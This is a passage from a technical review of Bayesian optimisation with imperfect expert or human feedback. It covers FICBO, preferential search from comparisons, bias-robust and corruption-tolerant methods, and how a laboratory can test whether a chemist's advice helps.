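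Chang, Loka and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference*, let the user supply a probability distribution over the optimum. They made each training task by drawing a distribution and then drawing the optimum from it. The distributions were therefore well calibrated in training, and the network had no examples from which to learn to discount an unreliable one. The method was competitive with πBO, but the distributions in that comparison were centred near the true optimum.

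In *End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes* (2023), Maraval, Grosnit and colleagues trained a network to choose the next test directly, without a separate acquisition function. Blumer and colleagues add expert feedback of unknown quality to this kind of optimiser. Their method, feedback-informed in-context black-box optimisation (FICBO), builds on the network from *ALINE* (2025).

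### Making the training tasks

Each FICBO training task has a random objective, a simulated expert, a pool of 200 candidate designs and a budget of 10 to 20 tests. The tasks come from two families, which differ in why the expert is imperfect. Blumer and colleagues trained a separate version of FICBO on each family.

In the partial-view family, which they call the additive prior, the expert and the optimiser receive different inputs. The expert sees one or two inputs, at most one of which the optimiser also sees. The objective is the weighted sum of $f_{\text{opt}}$ and $f_{\text{exp}}$ introduced earlier, with the weight $w$ on the expert's part varying evenly between 0.25 and 1 across tasks. The undistorted feedback is $g = f_{\text{exp}}$. The expert answers using a model fitted to private examples, three quarters of which lie in one to five clusters. The expert is therefore like a chemist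 whose experience covers only a few kinds of recipe.

In the mixed-factor family, called the mixture prior, the expert misjudges how much the factors matter. The objective is again the scaled sum of three hidden factors. The undistorted feedback is $g = \sum_k a_k z_k$, where the weights $a_k$ are random and the sum can include up to five decoy factors. The expert always takes into account $z_1$, one of the real factors, and notices each other factor with a probability of 80 per cent.

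The software then distorts $g$ with the errors of judgement listed earlier. Smooth biases, local errors and constant shifts each occur in 15 per cent of training batches, and complete failure occurs in 5 per cent.

Neither family includes an expert who ranks designs systematically backwards. The weight $w$ is at least 0.25 and the weights $a_k$ are never negative, so in every task feedback tends to rise with the objective before the distortions are applied. A reversed expert can arise only by chance, for example when the random function that represents complete failure tends to fall as the objective rises.

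### Inputs, outputs and reward

The network receives the inputs and the feedback for every design in the pool, plus the measured value for each design already tested. The transformer relates each untested design to the tested ones and to the rest of the pool. It has two outputs:

- a score for each untested design, which the software converts into the probability $\pi(x)$ of testing it next
- a predicted distribution $q(y \mid x)$ for its value, made of ten normal distributions

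During training, the software samples the next test from $\pi$, but in a real search it picks the design with the highest score.

The reward for a test is the improvement over the best earlier value, $y_t^*$:

$$r_t = \max(y_t - y_t^*,\, 0)$$

Each choice also gets credit for later rewards, discounted by 2 per cent per round:

$$G_t = \sum_{s \ge t} 0.98^{\,s-t}\, r_s$$

Suppose a search starts from a design worth 4 and then tests designs worth 7, 6 and 9. The rewards are 3, 0 and 2. The credit for the first choice is 3 + 0.98² × 2 = 4.92, and the credit for the second is 0.98 × 2 = 1.96, although it found nothing better. The network can therefore learn to make a test whose only immediate benefit is to expose a bad expert, if such tests tend to lead to better designs later.

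The training loss combines both outputs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{average of } \log q(y \mid x)\; -\; 10 \times \text{average of } \tilde{G}_t \log \pi(x_t)$$

The first average covers the kernel settings behind the objective and the designs whose values the network has not received. In the second, $\tilde{G}_t$ is the credit relative to the average for the same round across 200 simulated searches. Minimising the loss makes the predictions more accurate and choices with above-average credit more likely.

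Maraval and colleagues showed why rewards alone train an optimiser poorly. In a random search, the $t$-th test sets a new record with probability $1/t$, so 30 tests produce only about four records. Rewards do not become more frequent as the search improves, because a good search finds the best design early and earns nothing afterwards. Blumer and colleagues therefore trained FICBO on prediction alone for the first tenth of its training. The full training took 40 million simulated searches and about 70 hours on one graphics processor.

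### How trust arises

FICBO has no setting for how much to trust the expert. It assesses the expert by comparing the feedback with measured values at the tested designs. The network learned from its training tasks what each pattern of agreement usually implies about untested designs.

To calculate what a well-trained network should do, suppose the laboratory has tested four designs so different that the result for one doesn't help predict the result for another. Feedback and values both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the tests have no noise.

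| Design | Feedback | Value if the expert is right | Value if the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | 1.2 | −1.4 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| R | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| S | −1.5 | −1.4 | 1.2 |

Suppose also that the expert is one of four types: a partial-view expert with a weight of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, or a complete failure. Failure starts with a probability of 5 per cent, as in training, and the other types share the rest equally. If feedback $u$ has a correlation of $c$ with the objective, the value is normal with mean $cu$ and variance $1-c^2$. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

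| Type of expert | Correlation | Before the tests | After agreement | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0.75$ | 0.95 | 32% | 95% | 0% |
| $w = 0.5$ | 0.71 | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| $w = 0.25$ | 0.32 | 32% | 1% | 50% |
| Complete failure | 0 | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| Predicted value of a new design with feedback 2 | | 1.25 | 1.87 | 0.32 |

Four results can move the prediction a long way in either direction. After the reversal, the prediction is still above average, although the evidence suggests that this design is bad. The calculation can give the expert's advice less weight but cannot reverse it, because none of the expert types has a negative correlation. If we add a reversed expert with a correlation of −0.95 and a starting probability of 5 per cent, the same four results raise that expert's probability to over 99 per cent and lower the prediction for the new design to −1.89. What a network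 can infer about an expert likewise depends on which experts it was trained on.

### Results on the airfoil

In the experiments, each search started from one measured design and ran for 30 tests. The pools held 300 designs, or 123 for the architecture-search problem, and each experiment had 100 replicas. The table shows cumulative regret, as described earlier for the airfoil; lower is better.

| Method | Feedback from a rougher estimate of the right ratio | Feedback from lift alone |
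|---|---|---|
| FICBO, mixed factors | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| FICBO, partial view | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| πBO with expected improvement | 0.10 | 7.8 |
| πBO with the upper confidence bound | 0.11 | 8.2 |
| Random search | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Following the feedback | 0.02 | 24.2 |

FICBO did as well as blindly trusting the feedback when the feedback was good. When the feedback ignored drag, FICBO's regret was about half that of πBO. The difference between the two versions of FICBO on the lift problem is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

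Blumer and colleagues also tracked how many of FICBO's five highest-scoring designs were among the expert's top five. The two lists stayed almost identical with the good feedback, but the overlap disappeared within a few tests with lift alone, as expected if FICBO was learning from the results.

### Reactor, architecture search and test functions

On the chemical reactor, where the feedback is the share of A that has reacted, the partial-view version coped better than the mixed-factor version. The overlap in top designs was near zero almost from the start, and Blumer and colleagues interpret this as FICBO avoiding the feedback. However, the overlap is not very informative here. By their formulas, more than four fifths of the possible designs convert over 99 per cent of A, so the expert's top five are barely distinguishable from hundreds of others, and FICBO could follow the feedback closely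 and still choose a different five.

In the architecture search, the designs are small image-recognition networks. The objective is their accuracy on a hard set of images, and the feedback is their accuracy on an easier set. The feedback is useful but doesn't identify the best network, and FICBO's overlap with the feedback fell gradually as results came in.

Blumer and colleagues also ran 13 standard test-function problems with two kinds of expert. The first takes a single input and returns the objective's average over the other inputs. The second is a simple regression model fitted to about 50 examples of that same input.

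| Method | Averaging expert | Regression expert |
|---|---|---|
| FICBO, mixed factors | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| FICBO, partial view | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Following the feedback | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| πBO with the upper confidence bound | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Similar network, feedback as an ordinary input | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Gaussian process model of objective and feedback | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| Similar network without feedback | 8.5 | 8.5 |
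| Random search | 12.2 | 12.9 |

Treating the feedback as an ordinary input gained much less from it than FICBO did, so the training on experts of varying quality mattered. But part of FICBO's advantage over the network without feedback comes from the design of the test problems. Seven of the 13 functions have a third input that the expert sees but the optimiser does not receive, so no method could learn about that input without the feedback.

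The πBO results in both tables come from a network surrogate, which Blumer and colleagues chose so that the methods would differ only in how they use feedback. When they instead gave πBO an ordinary Gaussian process, refitted after every test, it did better on the 13 functions, and FICBO's lead shrank. FICBO's twofold lead on the airfoil may therefore be partly due to πBO having a weak surrogate. The two methods performed about equally when Blumer and colleagues added a false peak to the feedback, placed at random and higher than the best real value.

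### Smooth feedback that ranks designs wrongly

The hardest test uses the Branin function, with feedback that is a copy of the objective except for a different weight on one large term. Blumer and colleagues used three weights, and their formulas imply correlations between feedback and objective of about 0.99, 0.08 and −0.79.

At 0.99, all the methods that used feedback benefited strongly, and at 0.08, FICBO remained competitive. At −0.79, the feedback led the methods that relied heavily on it towards poor designs. Blumer and colleagues list this as a difficult case for FICBO that its training did not cover. It is difficult because the training families gave FICBO almost no opportunity to learn to reverse an expert's advice. Adding reversed experts to the training tasks looks easy, though it might make FICBO slower to rely on good experts.

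### What the training has to contain

Blumer and colleagues retrained FICBO with parts of the training tasks missing and repeated the airfoil searches.

| Training tasks | Rougher estimate of the right ratio | Lift alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed factors | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| Mixed factors, no distortions | 0.03 | 10.4 |
| Partial view | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| Partial view, no distortions | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| Partial view, no fitted expert model | 0.04 | 5.2 |
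| Partial view, no fitted expert model, no distortions | 0.03 | 7.0 |
| Expert reports the objective itself, with distortions | 0.02 | 24.6 |

Without distortions, the mixed-factor version did only slightly better than random search on the lift problem. The partial-view version's performance fell much less, perhaps because fitting a model to a few clustered examples already makes the expert's answers unreliable.

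In the last row, the training experts were noisy and sometimes biased, but they all tried to report the objective. The resulting network followed the lift feedback as closely as the rule that tests designs in the expert's order. Training with noise and bias alone did not prepare it for an expert who reports something other than the objective. A laboratory that trains its own version should therefore include such experts in the training.

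All seven networks did well when the feedback was good, so a trial run with a reliable expert would not have revealed which were dangerous.

A related method for designing experiments supports the same conclusion. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents IMBUE, which chooses experiments to estimate unknown quantities rather than to find the best design. It can use data from earlier experiments, and a separate filter discards data that do not seem to fit. In training, 30 per cent of the earlier experiments were irrelevant.

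One test estimated a person's preferences from ten choices, with data from five earlier people as extra input. The scores measure the information gained, so higher is better.

| Version | Relevant data | Irrelevant data |
|---|---|---|
| Existing network, not trained on such data | 13.07 | 10.16 |
| Same network, trained on the 70/30 mix | 13.52 | 12.23 |
| IMBUE without the filter | 13.99 | 12.97 |
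| IMBUE | 13.93 | 13.14 |

IMBUE scored 13.46 with no extra data. Training on the mix recovered about 2.1 points of the loss from irrelevant data, and a better input format recovered another 0.7. The filter added 0.2, which is within the margin of error. Zhao and colleagues note that the filter is less reliable in the first few rounds, when there are few results to compare with. A battery laboratory makes a large share of its decisions in those rounds.

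### Using it in a laboratory

FICBO is not ready for the electrolyte search. Blumer and colleagues trained separate networks for one, two and three inputs, so a search over five ingredients would need a new network. The 70 hours of training are no obstacle, since testing one cell takes longer, but nobody knows how well the method works with more than three inputs.

The method also needs feedback on every design in the pool. At half a minute each, 300 answers would take a chemist two and a half hours. Blumer and colleagues suggest asking about a few designs and fitting a model to the answers, which adds another source of bias. The chemist can't revise the answers during the search, because FICBO assumes the feedback stays fixed.

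If the laboratory picks a pool of 300 at random from a space of 100,000 recipes, there is only a 26 per cent chance that it contains any of the 100 best. Blumer and colleagues tried adjusting the designs during the search instead of keeping to a fixed pool. This improved the results slightly but required about 1,000 extra answers from the expert before every test, which only a simulator could supply. *In-Context Batch Black-box Optimization via Flow Matching* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to propose designs anywhere in the space, without a pool, but the network doesn't use expert feedback.

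The expert feedback in the FICBO experiments came from formulas, simulations and fitted models, and no people took part. The families of training experts are the researchers' guesses about how experts fail. Müller and colleagues and Chang and colleagues warn that networks of this kind become less reliable on data unlike their training data. Blumer and colleagues describe how to compare an expert's errors with those in the training tasks, but the comparison requires the true values of the designs, so a laboratory could use it only on past projects.

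If the laboratory has such records, it can test how soon FICBO stops following wrong advice by giving it the chemist's old predictions and revealing the measured values one at a time. The laboratory should also repeat the test with the predictions reversed, since the training tasks barely cover that case.

FICBO lacks a no-harm guarantee, but a laboratory can get COBOL's guarantee, with the same limits, by using FICBO to propose the guided candidate and an ordinary Gaussian process to run the two checks.

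## When the expert's judgement is the only measurement

Every method so far uses test results to limit the influence of a mistaken expert. A search for the best taste or the most comfortable fit has no such results. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from food research. An extruder turns powdered ingredients into a fibrous meat substitute, and an operator looks for the best temperature, water feed and screw speed by judging the overall quality of the product.

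If the aim is a product that customers will like, the operator's judgement is a stand-in for theirs and may be biased.

### Three samples, three explanations

Suppose the operator scores samples P, Q and R so many times that the noise averages out. The average score is $s(x) = f(x) + b(x)$, where $f$ is the quality we care about and $b$ is the operator's bias. The table shows three combinations of $f$ and $b$ that produce the same scores.

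| Sample | Score | Case 1: quality, bias | Case 2: quality, bias | Case 3: quality, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 7, 0 | 5, +2 | 5, +2 |
| Q | 6 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 4, +2 |
| R | 4 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 7, −3 |
| Best sample | | P | Q | R |

We can't distinguish these cases by collecting more scores from the same operator or by using a better surrogate, because any $f$ fits the data exactly if we set $b = s - f$. To choose between them, we have to assume something about the bias or measure quality in another way.

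- Bounded errors: if no score is off by more than 0.4, P is the best sample, because its lead of 1 is more than twice that. If scores can be off by 1, Q might be better than P, but by at most 1.
- Rare errors: this helps if the errors are slips in single answers, because the median of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 is still 7. It doesn't help if the operator always misjudges one of the three samples, since any of them could then be the best.
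- A shared bias: if the operator is equally harsh on all three samples, P is the best, however harsh the operator is.
- Independent checks: if a tasting panel rates P at 5 and Q at 6, Q is better than P. R could still be the best, unless we know that the operator hasn't underrated it by more than 2.

### Searching from comparisons alone

Preferential Bayesian optimisation avoids the problem by making the operator's hidden preference the objective. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2017) defines the task as finding the optimum of a function that the software can query only through pairwise comparisons, using as few comparisons as possible. The surrogate is a Gaussian process over the hidden preference score, and a comparison model such as Bradley–Terry links that score to the operator's choices. The software has to approximate the surrogate's mean and variance because a choice between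 two designs isn't a normally distributed measurement.

The main difficulty is choosing which pairs to compare. Expected improvement extends easily to pairs, but it can concentrate on designs that already look good. A later rule, EUBO, picks the pair whose better member has the highest expected score. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) cites a simulated tuning study in which EUBO satisfied users' preferences sooner than random search. In *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, Wu and Gardner (2026) derived an exact formula for the pair that should most improve the final recommendation. The resulting rule often beat existing ones, though they also give a case where it does poorly. In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) found that searching locally can substantially reduce cumulative regret in problems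 with many inputs.

### What noisy choices cost

Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, proved that as the required accuracy rises, the number of comparisons a search needs grows at the same rate as the number of numerical scores it would need. For smooth kernels, that rate is roughly $1/\epsilon^2$, where the best design's chance of beating the recommended one may exceed 50 per cent by at most $\epsilon$.

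Telling two close settings apart still takes many comparisons. If the operator prefers one sample to another 55 per cent of the time, it takes about 400 independent answers to put that rate two standard errors above chance. An operator who makes 30 samples in a day can't separate such close settings, although choosing the wrong one would matter little.

Comparing very unequal samples is wasteful too, because if the operator picks the same one every time, another answer adds almost no information about how much better it is. In the Bradley–Terry model, the number of answers needed to estimate a difference in hidden scores to a given precision is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the first sample. This factor is 4 for equal samples and more than 22,000 for samples whose scores differ by 10. An earlier regret bound contained the square of the factor's largest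 value.

Kayal and colleagues removed this factor from the leading term with an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the expert compares the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes, and the algorithm then drops every design that very probably loses to another, so later comparisons are between designs of similar quality. The algorithm had lower average regret than an earlier method on all their test problems, including one with 275 restaurants and preferences taken from Yelp ratings.

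The theorem assumes that one fixed score explains all the answers. Ou and colleagues point out that people may change their objective during the search, and a model with a fixed score will treat the change as noise.

### When the operator can't tell

Operators often can't say which of two samples is better, for example when both are poor in different ways. Erarslan and colleagues add this answer to the comparison model. The operator perceives the difference in quality $\Delta$ plus random noise, and names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold $\gamma$:

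$$P(\text{new sample better}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - \gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right), \qquad P(\text{old sample better}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - \gamma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

The remaining probability goes to "can't tell". With $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the operator answers "can't tell" 38 per cent of the time when the two samples are equal. If the new sample is better by 1, the operator prefers it 69 per cent of the time, answers "can't tell" 24 per cent of the time and picks the wrong one 7 per cent of the time. A "can't tell" answer is therefore evidence that the samples are close, which the software can use.

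The method also needs only one new sample for each comparison, because it compares that sample with the previous one. Most preferential searches need two. In simulations, this worked best when making a sample cost about as much as judging it. When making a sample was much more expensive, it was better to compare each new sample with several old ones. The extruder operators couldn't do that because they had to judge each sample while it was warm.

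On seven test functions, between 10 and 34 per cent of random pairs were too close for the simulated expert to tell apart. After 30 rounds, the method had the lowest average regret on all seven. On the Branin function, its regret was 0.020, compared with 0.031 for the same method without the threshold and 0.034 for EUBO. When the simulated expert could tell every pair apart, EUBO had the lowest regret.

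Three operators then used the method on the extruder for 30 rounds each. All three were satisfied with the recommended settings, and none found settings they preferred when they made one to four further attempts of their own. This shows that the method is practical, but the operators whose answers guided the search also judged the result, so a shared bias about texture would have gone unnoticed.

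### A bias that both designs share

Some biases come from the occasion and not from the design. An operator may get stricter as the day goes on, or a measuring instrument may recalibrate itself. Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, write the score in round $t$ as

$$y_t = f(x_t) + b_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $b_t$ can change every round but doesn't depend on the design in that round. The search can then recover $f$ up to a constant, which is enough to find the best design.

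Suppose P has a quality of 7 and Q a quality of 6. In the morning the operator has no bias and gives Q a 6. In the afternoon the operator is 3 points too harsh and gives P a 4, so Q looks better by 2. If the operator scores both in the afternoon, P gets a 4 and Q gets a 3, and the difference of 1 is correct.

The operator may get harsher between the two tastings, say from −3 to −3.5. If P comes first, P scores 4 and Q scores 2.5, a difference of 1.5. If Q comes first, P scores 3.5 and Q scores 3, a difference of 0.5. Choosing the order at random makes the average difference 1, which is again correct.

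Kirschner and Krause also describe a version that needs only one tasting per round. The software picks P or Q at random, doubles the score, and flips its sign if it picked Q. With a bias of −3, the result is either 8 or −6, and the average is again 1. This version is much noisier, because each result is 7 away from the average. Their noise bound for it includes only the bias and the measurement noise, but the size of the objective matters too, since even with no bias the results would be 14 and −12. Adding a bound on the objective fixes the theorem without changing how fast regret grows.

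With two tastings, the regret bound depends on how much the bias changes between them, not on how large it is. Regret can therefore grow more slowly than the number of tests even if the bias drifts without limit. In a simulation with such a drift, the two-tasting method performed well, while the average regret of the one-tasting method and an ordinary upper confidence bound search did not shrink. When the bias came from an instrument that kept recalibrating, the ordinary search did about as well as the two-tasting method. In a simpler test without bias, the ordinary search did best.

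Comparing two designs doesn't remove a bias that depends on the design. In case 2 of the first table, the operator overrates P by 2, so P scores 1 higher than Q in every comparison when it should score 1 lower. The method also assumes that the first sample doesn't affect the judgement of the second, which may be false for food.

The extruder search has a related weakness, because the newer sample is always fresher. Erarslan and colleagues don't model order effects. If the operator favours fresh samples by 0.1, ten successive comparisons can make the last setting look better than the first by 1, until the search returns to similar settings and the answers conflict. Occasionally remaking the old sample and tasting the two in random order would reveal this bias.

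### A limited total of corruption

Other searches have a real measurement, but some of the records are wrong. A sensor fails, or someone swaps two labels. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, allow an adversary to add an error $c_t(x)$ to each result. The error can depend on the design, but there is a limit on the total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_x |c_t(x)| \le C$$

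In their example, the adversary lowers results near the true optimum by a third of the optimum's value until its reductions total 3.5. An ordinary upper confidence bound search stops sampling that region early and does not return to it in the 50 tests shown.

The solution is to widen the uncertainty band. Corruption can move the surrogate's mean by at most $C\sigma(x)/\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the noise variance in the surrogate, so the search adds $C/\sqrt{\lambda}$ to the multiplier on $\sigma(x)$. Suppose the corrupted region has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, and a well-tested alternative has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.1. With a multiplier of 2, the upper bounds are 4 and 5.2, so the search keeps sampling the alternative. If $C = 3.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the multiplier becomes 5.5 and the bounds become 5.75 and 5.55, so the search returns to the corrupted region.

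This adds a term proportional to $C\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ to the usual regret bound, even if no corruption occurs. When $C$ is unknown, Bogunovic and colleagues run about $\log_2 T$ searches side by side, each half as often as the one before. The rarely run searches encounter little corruption, so their results can override those of the others. With 30 tests there would be five searches, and the most robust one would run about once, so this approach needs many more tests.

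A limit on the total error suits occasional faults. An operator who marks every sample down by 0.5 accumulates a total error of 15 over 30 tastings, although this constant error is harmless and comparing samples would remove it. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (2022) continues this line of work, and its regret bounds also depend on the total error.

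### A few errors of any size

One very large error can exceed any reasonable bound on the total error, so Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2026) limit the number of corrupted results, $T_c$, but not their size. The surrogate in the electrolyte example has a prior mean of 3, a prior variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1. With these values, a faulty record of −997 would lower the predicted value of that recipe to −797.

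Their method, RCGP-UCB, gives less weight to results that are far from a reference value $g(x)$. It replaces the noise variance $\tau^2$ of result $i$ with

$$\tau^2\left(1 + \frac{e_i^2}{c^2}\right), \qquad e_i = \max\{|y_i - g(x_i)| - L,\; 0\}$$

and also makes a small correction to the recorded value. Results within $L$ of the reference keep their full weight, and $c$ sets how quickly the weight falls beyond that. With $g = 3$, $L = 5$ and $c = 1$, the record of −997 lowers the prediction only from 3 to 2.996. A less extreme record of −7 lowers it to 1.6, compared with −5 in the ordinary surrogate.

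The theory assumes that every uncorrupted result lies within $L$ of the reference, and that the user knows $T_c$ and a bound on the size of the objective. One version of the method keeps the reference at zero. An adaptive version takes it from a second, more cautious surrogate. Without corruption, both have the same regret bound as the ordinary search, up to a constant. With corruption, and leaving out logarithms, both bounds take the form $F\sqrt{T\beta_T(T_c + \gamma_T)}$, where $\beta_T$ comes from the ordinary bound. The factor $F$ depends on the version:

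$$F_{\text{fixed}} = \Psi + \Psi\sqrt{T_c}, \qquad F_{\text{adaptive}} = 1 + \Psi^2 T_c$$

Here $\Psi = \sqrt{1 + r + r^2}$, where $r$ is $T_c$ times the ratio of prior variance to noise variance. The next table gives $F$ when the prior variance is four times the noise variance.

| Corrupted results | Fixed reference | Adaptive reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 22 |
| 2 | 21 | 147 |
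| 5 | 66 | 2,106 |

In a search with 30 tests, a single corrupted result makes the bound useless. At the square-root rate described for COBOL, a bound nine times as high needs about 80 times as many tests to reach the same level. In the long run, the bounds grow more slowly than $T$ only if the number of corrupted results grows more slowly than $T^{1/4}$ with a fixed reference, or $T^{1/7}$ with an adaptive one. A search 10,000 times as long can therefore have less than ten times as many corrupted results with a fixed reference, and less than four times as many with an adaptive one.

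Ezzerg and colleagues consider these limits, which come from the proofs, too cautious. In their experiments, they corrupted about $T^{1/3}$ results, more than the bounds cover, and ran each search ten times.

- On the Forrester test function, an adversary who knew the optimum lowered results near it and raised results far from it. The ordinary search had the highest regret, and the adaptive version did well. Without corruption, both versions matched the ordinary search.
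- In tuning an image classifier, simulated crashes returned a score of −2. Both versions coped, as did an older method that discards outliers.
- In a landing simulation with 36 inputs, no search had settled after 300 tests. Both versions beat the ordinary search, while the other robust methods did worse than it.

In these experiments, the software estimated $T_c$ by counting the results outside the $L$ band, and the theorems don't cover this way of estimating it. A laboratory that knows a test has crashed should record it as missing, since the method is meant for faults that nobody noticed. The method also can't correct a biased expert, because an operator who overrates P by 2 gives scores well inside the band, and they count in full.

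### Several imperfect judges

Asking more people seems an obvious remedy. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that acts in $K$ episodes. After each episode, $M$ sources say whether they prefer the learner's behaviour to a fixed reference. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's behaviour can differ from the correct probability by at most $\omega$ in total across the $K$ episodes.

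They prove that, in the worst case, no method can have regret lower than about the larger of $\sqrt{K/M}$ and $\omega$. Their method comes close to this when the learner knows how its environment responds to its actions. With $K = 30$ comparisons, and leaving out constants, increasing the number of judges $M$ from one to four lowers the first term, which comes from noise, from 5.5 to 2.7. If each judge's probabilities are off by 0.1 every time, the bias term $\omega$ is 3 however many judges there are, so adding judges helps only until the noise term falls below 3.

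Shi and colleagues also prove that, in a case they construct, a learner that pools all the answers and allows only for random noise has regret of at least about $\omega\sqrt{K}$, up to a maximum of $K$. With $K = 10{,}000$ episodes and $\omega = 10$, that is a regret of 1,000, whereas the best possible rate gives about 100 with one source and 10 with a hundred. The biased answers shift the learner's estimate, its uncertainty band is too narrow to include the truth, and it keeps choosing options that the bias makes look better. Their method limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons about which the learner is still uncertain. The rates apply to their setting, but a preferential search that has no term for bias can fail in the same way.

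### A few independent checks

Even unlimited feedback of one kind can leave the best choice undetermined. Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026) prove this in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* for a system that recommends options such as hotels after users state their priorities.

Suppose hotel A scores 0.9 for price and 0.1 for cleanliness, and hotel B scores 0.6 for both. A user who gives price a weight of 1 and cleanliness a weight of 0 prefers A, by 0.9 to 0.6. A user with weights of 3 and 2 prefers B, by 3.0 to 2.9. In Cao and colleagues' model, only the difference between the weights affects what users say, so both users name price first 73 per cent of the time. A system that learns only from these statements can keep recommending the wrong hotel for ever. They solve the problem by also observing how satisfied users are with the hotels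 they get.

A trained tasting panel could do the same for the extruder. The panel's scores would become the objective and the operator's judgements an auxiliary source, so the discrepancy model described earlier could estimate the operator's bias. Panel tests are already part of the later stages of this research, so the company would only need to send the panel a few samples before the search ends, including some that the operator disliked.

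## Testing whether the expert helps

A battery laboratory gets an independent result every week, so it doesn't need a separate check on its chemist, as a food company needs a tasting panel to check its operator. To test whether the chemist's advice helps, the laboratory would compare four searches with the same starting cells and number of tests. One uses the chemist's feedback, one is plain Bayesian optimisation, one lets the chemist pick every recipe unaided, and one picks recipes at random.

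| Comparison | What it means if the first does better |
|---|---|
| Search with the expert, plain search | The feedback improved the search |
| Search with the expert, expert alone | The software improved on the expert's own choices |
| Plain search, random search | The surrogate learned something about the objective |
| Expert alone, random search | The expert knows something about this problem |

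The top row shows whether to consult the chemist, and the other rows help explain the result. For example, if plain Bayesian optimisation does no better than random search, its surrogate probably has the wrong settings, so beating it is weak evidence that the chemist helps.

The expert-alone search matters because an expert and an optimiser together can do worse than one of them alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. MIT Sloan reports that, on average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Few of those tasks resembled a search for a recipe, but the result is a good reason to test the expert and the optimiser separately as well as together.

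Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, describe two ways to measure how much better a new search does than a reference search. The acceleration factor is the number of tests the reference search needs to reach a target, divided by the number the new search needs. If plain Bayesian optimisation takes 30 tests to reach 900 cycles and the search with the chemist takes 20, the acceleration factor is 1.5. The laboratory should choose the target beforehand, because the factor can vary greatly with the target. The enhancement factor is the best value the new search finds in a given number of tests, divided by the best value the reference search finds in the same number.

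In the reviewed studies, the median acceleration factor was 6, most often measured against random sampling. A search that uses an expert and is six times as fast as random search may therefore be just as fast without the expert.

Starting both searches from the same designs makes the comparison fair and more precise. Suppose the final results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and the expert improves them by 0.5 on average. If the searches start from separate designs, detecting this improvement at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent probability takes about 63 runs of each. If sharing the starting designs gives paired runs a correlation of 0.5, about 32 pairs are enough.

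The budget also has to include the expert's time. Suppose the chemist answers 100 questions in 50 minutes at $120 an hour, which costs $100, and this shortens the search from 30 tests to 24. The total falls from $3,000 to $2,500 if each test costs $100, but rises from $300 to $340 if each test costs $10.

### Rehearsing with simulated experts

Four searches of 30 tests would take 120 weeks, so the laboratory has to make most of the comparison on a computer. It can use several artificial objectives with as many inputs as the real one, or a surrogate fitted to the results of an earlier project. It then runs the planned method many times with each of these simulated experts:

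- one who reports the objective accurately
- one who adds random noise
- one who sees only some of the inputs
- one who is right everywhere except for a single false peak
- one whose answers are unrelated to the objective
- one who ranks designs in reverse

The laboratory can use the rehearsal to estimate how many tests good advice would save and how many each kind of bad advice would waste. It should look at the worst runs as well as the average, since it will run the real search only once.

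A trial run that simulates only random noise in the expert's scores is too easy a test. Suppose the true values of 100,000 recipes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One expert's scores are the true values plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. Another expert scores every recipe exactly, except for 1,000 typical recipes in one region, which they overrate by 4.

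| Expert | Correlation with the true values | Average true value of the expert's top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.00 | 3.4 |
| Random noise | 0.93 | 3.1 |
| One false peak | 0.93 | 1.8 |

The two flawed experts have the same correlation with the truth, but the second expert's top 100 recipes all lie in the false peak. A surrogate that pools information from similar recipes averages out many random errors, but not an error that similar recipes share. The laboratory should place the false peak at random and make it higher than the best real value, as Blumer and colleagues did.

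*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* uses the easier kind of test on five of its six problems. Its simulated expert compares designs by their true values plus random noise, and names the slice of the space that contains the optimum. The adversarial version names a poor slice, and the least accurate expert is right half the time. None of these experts makes systematic errors in ranking designs.

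### A rehearsal in which guessing was enough

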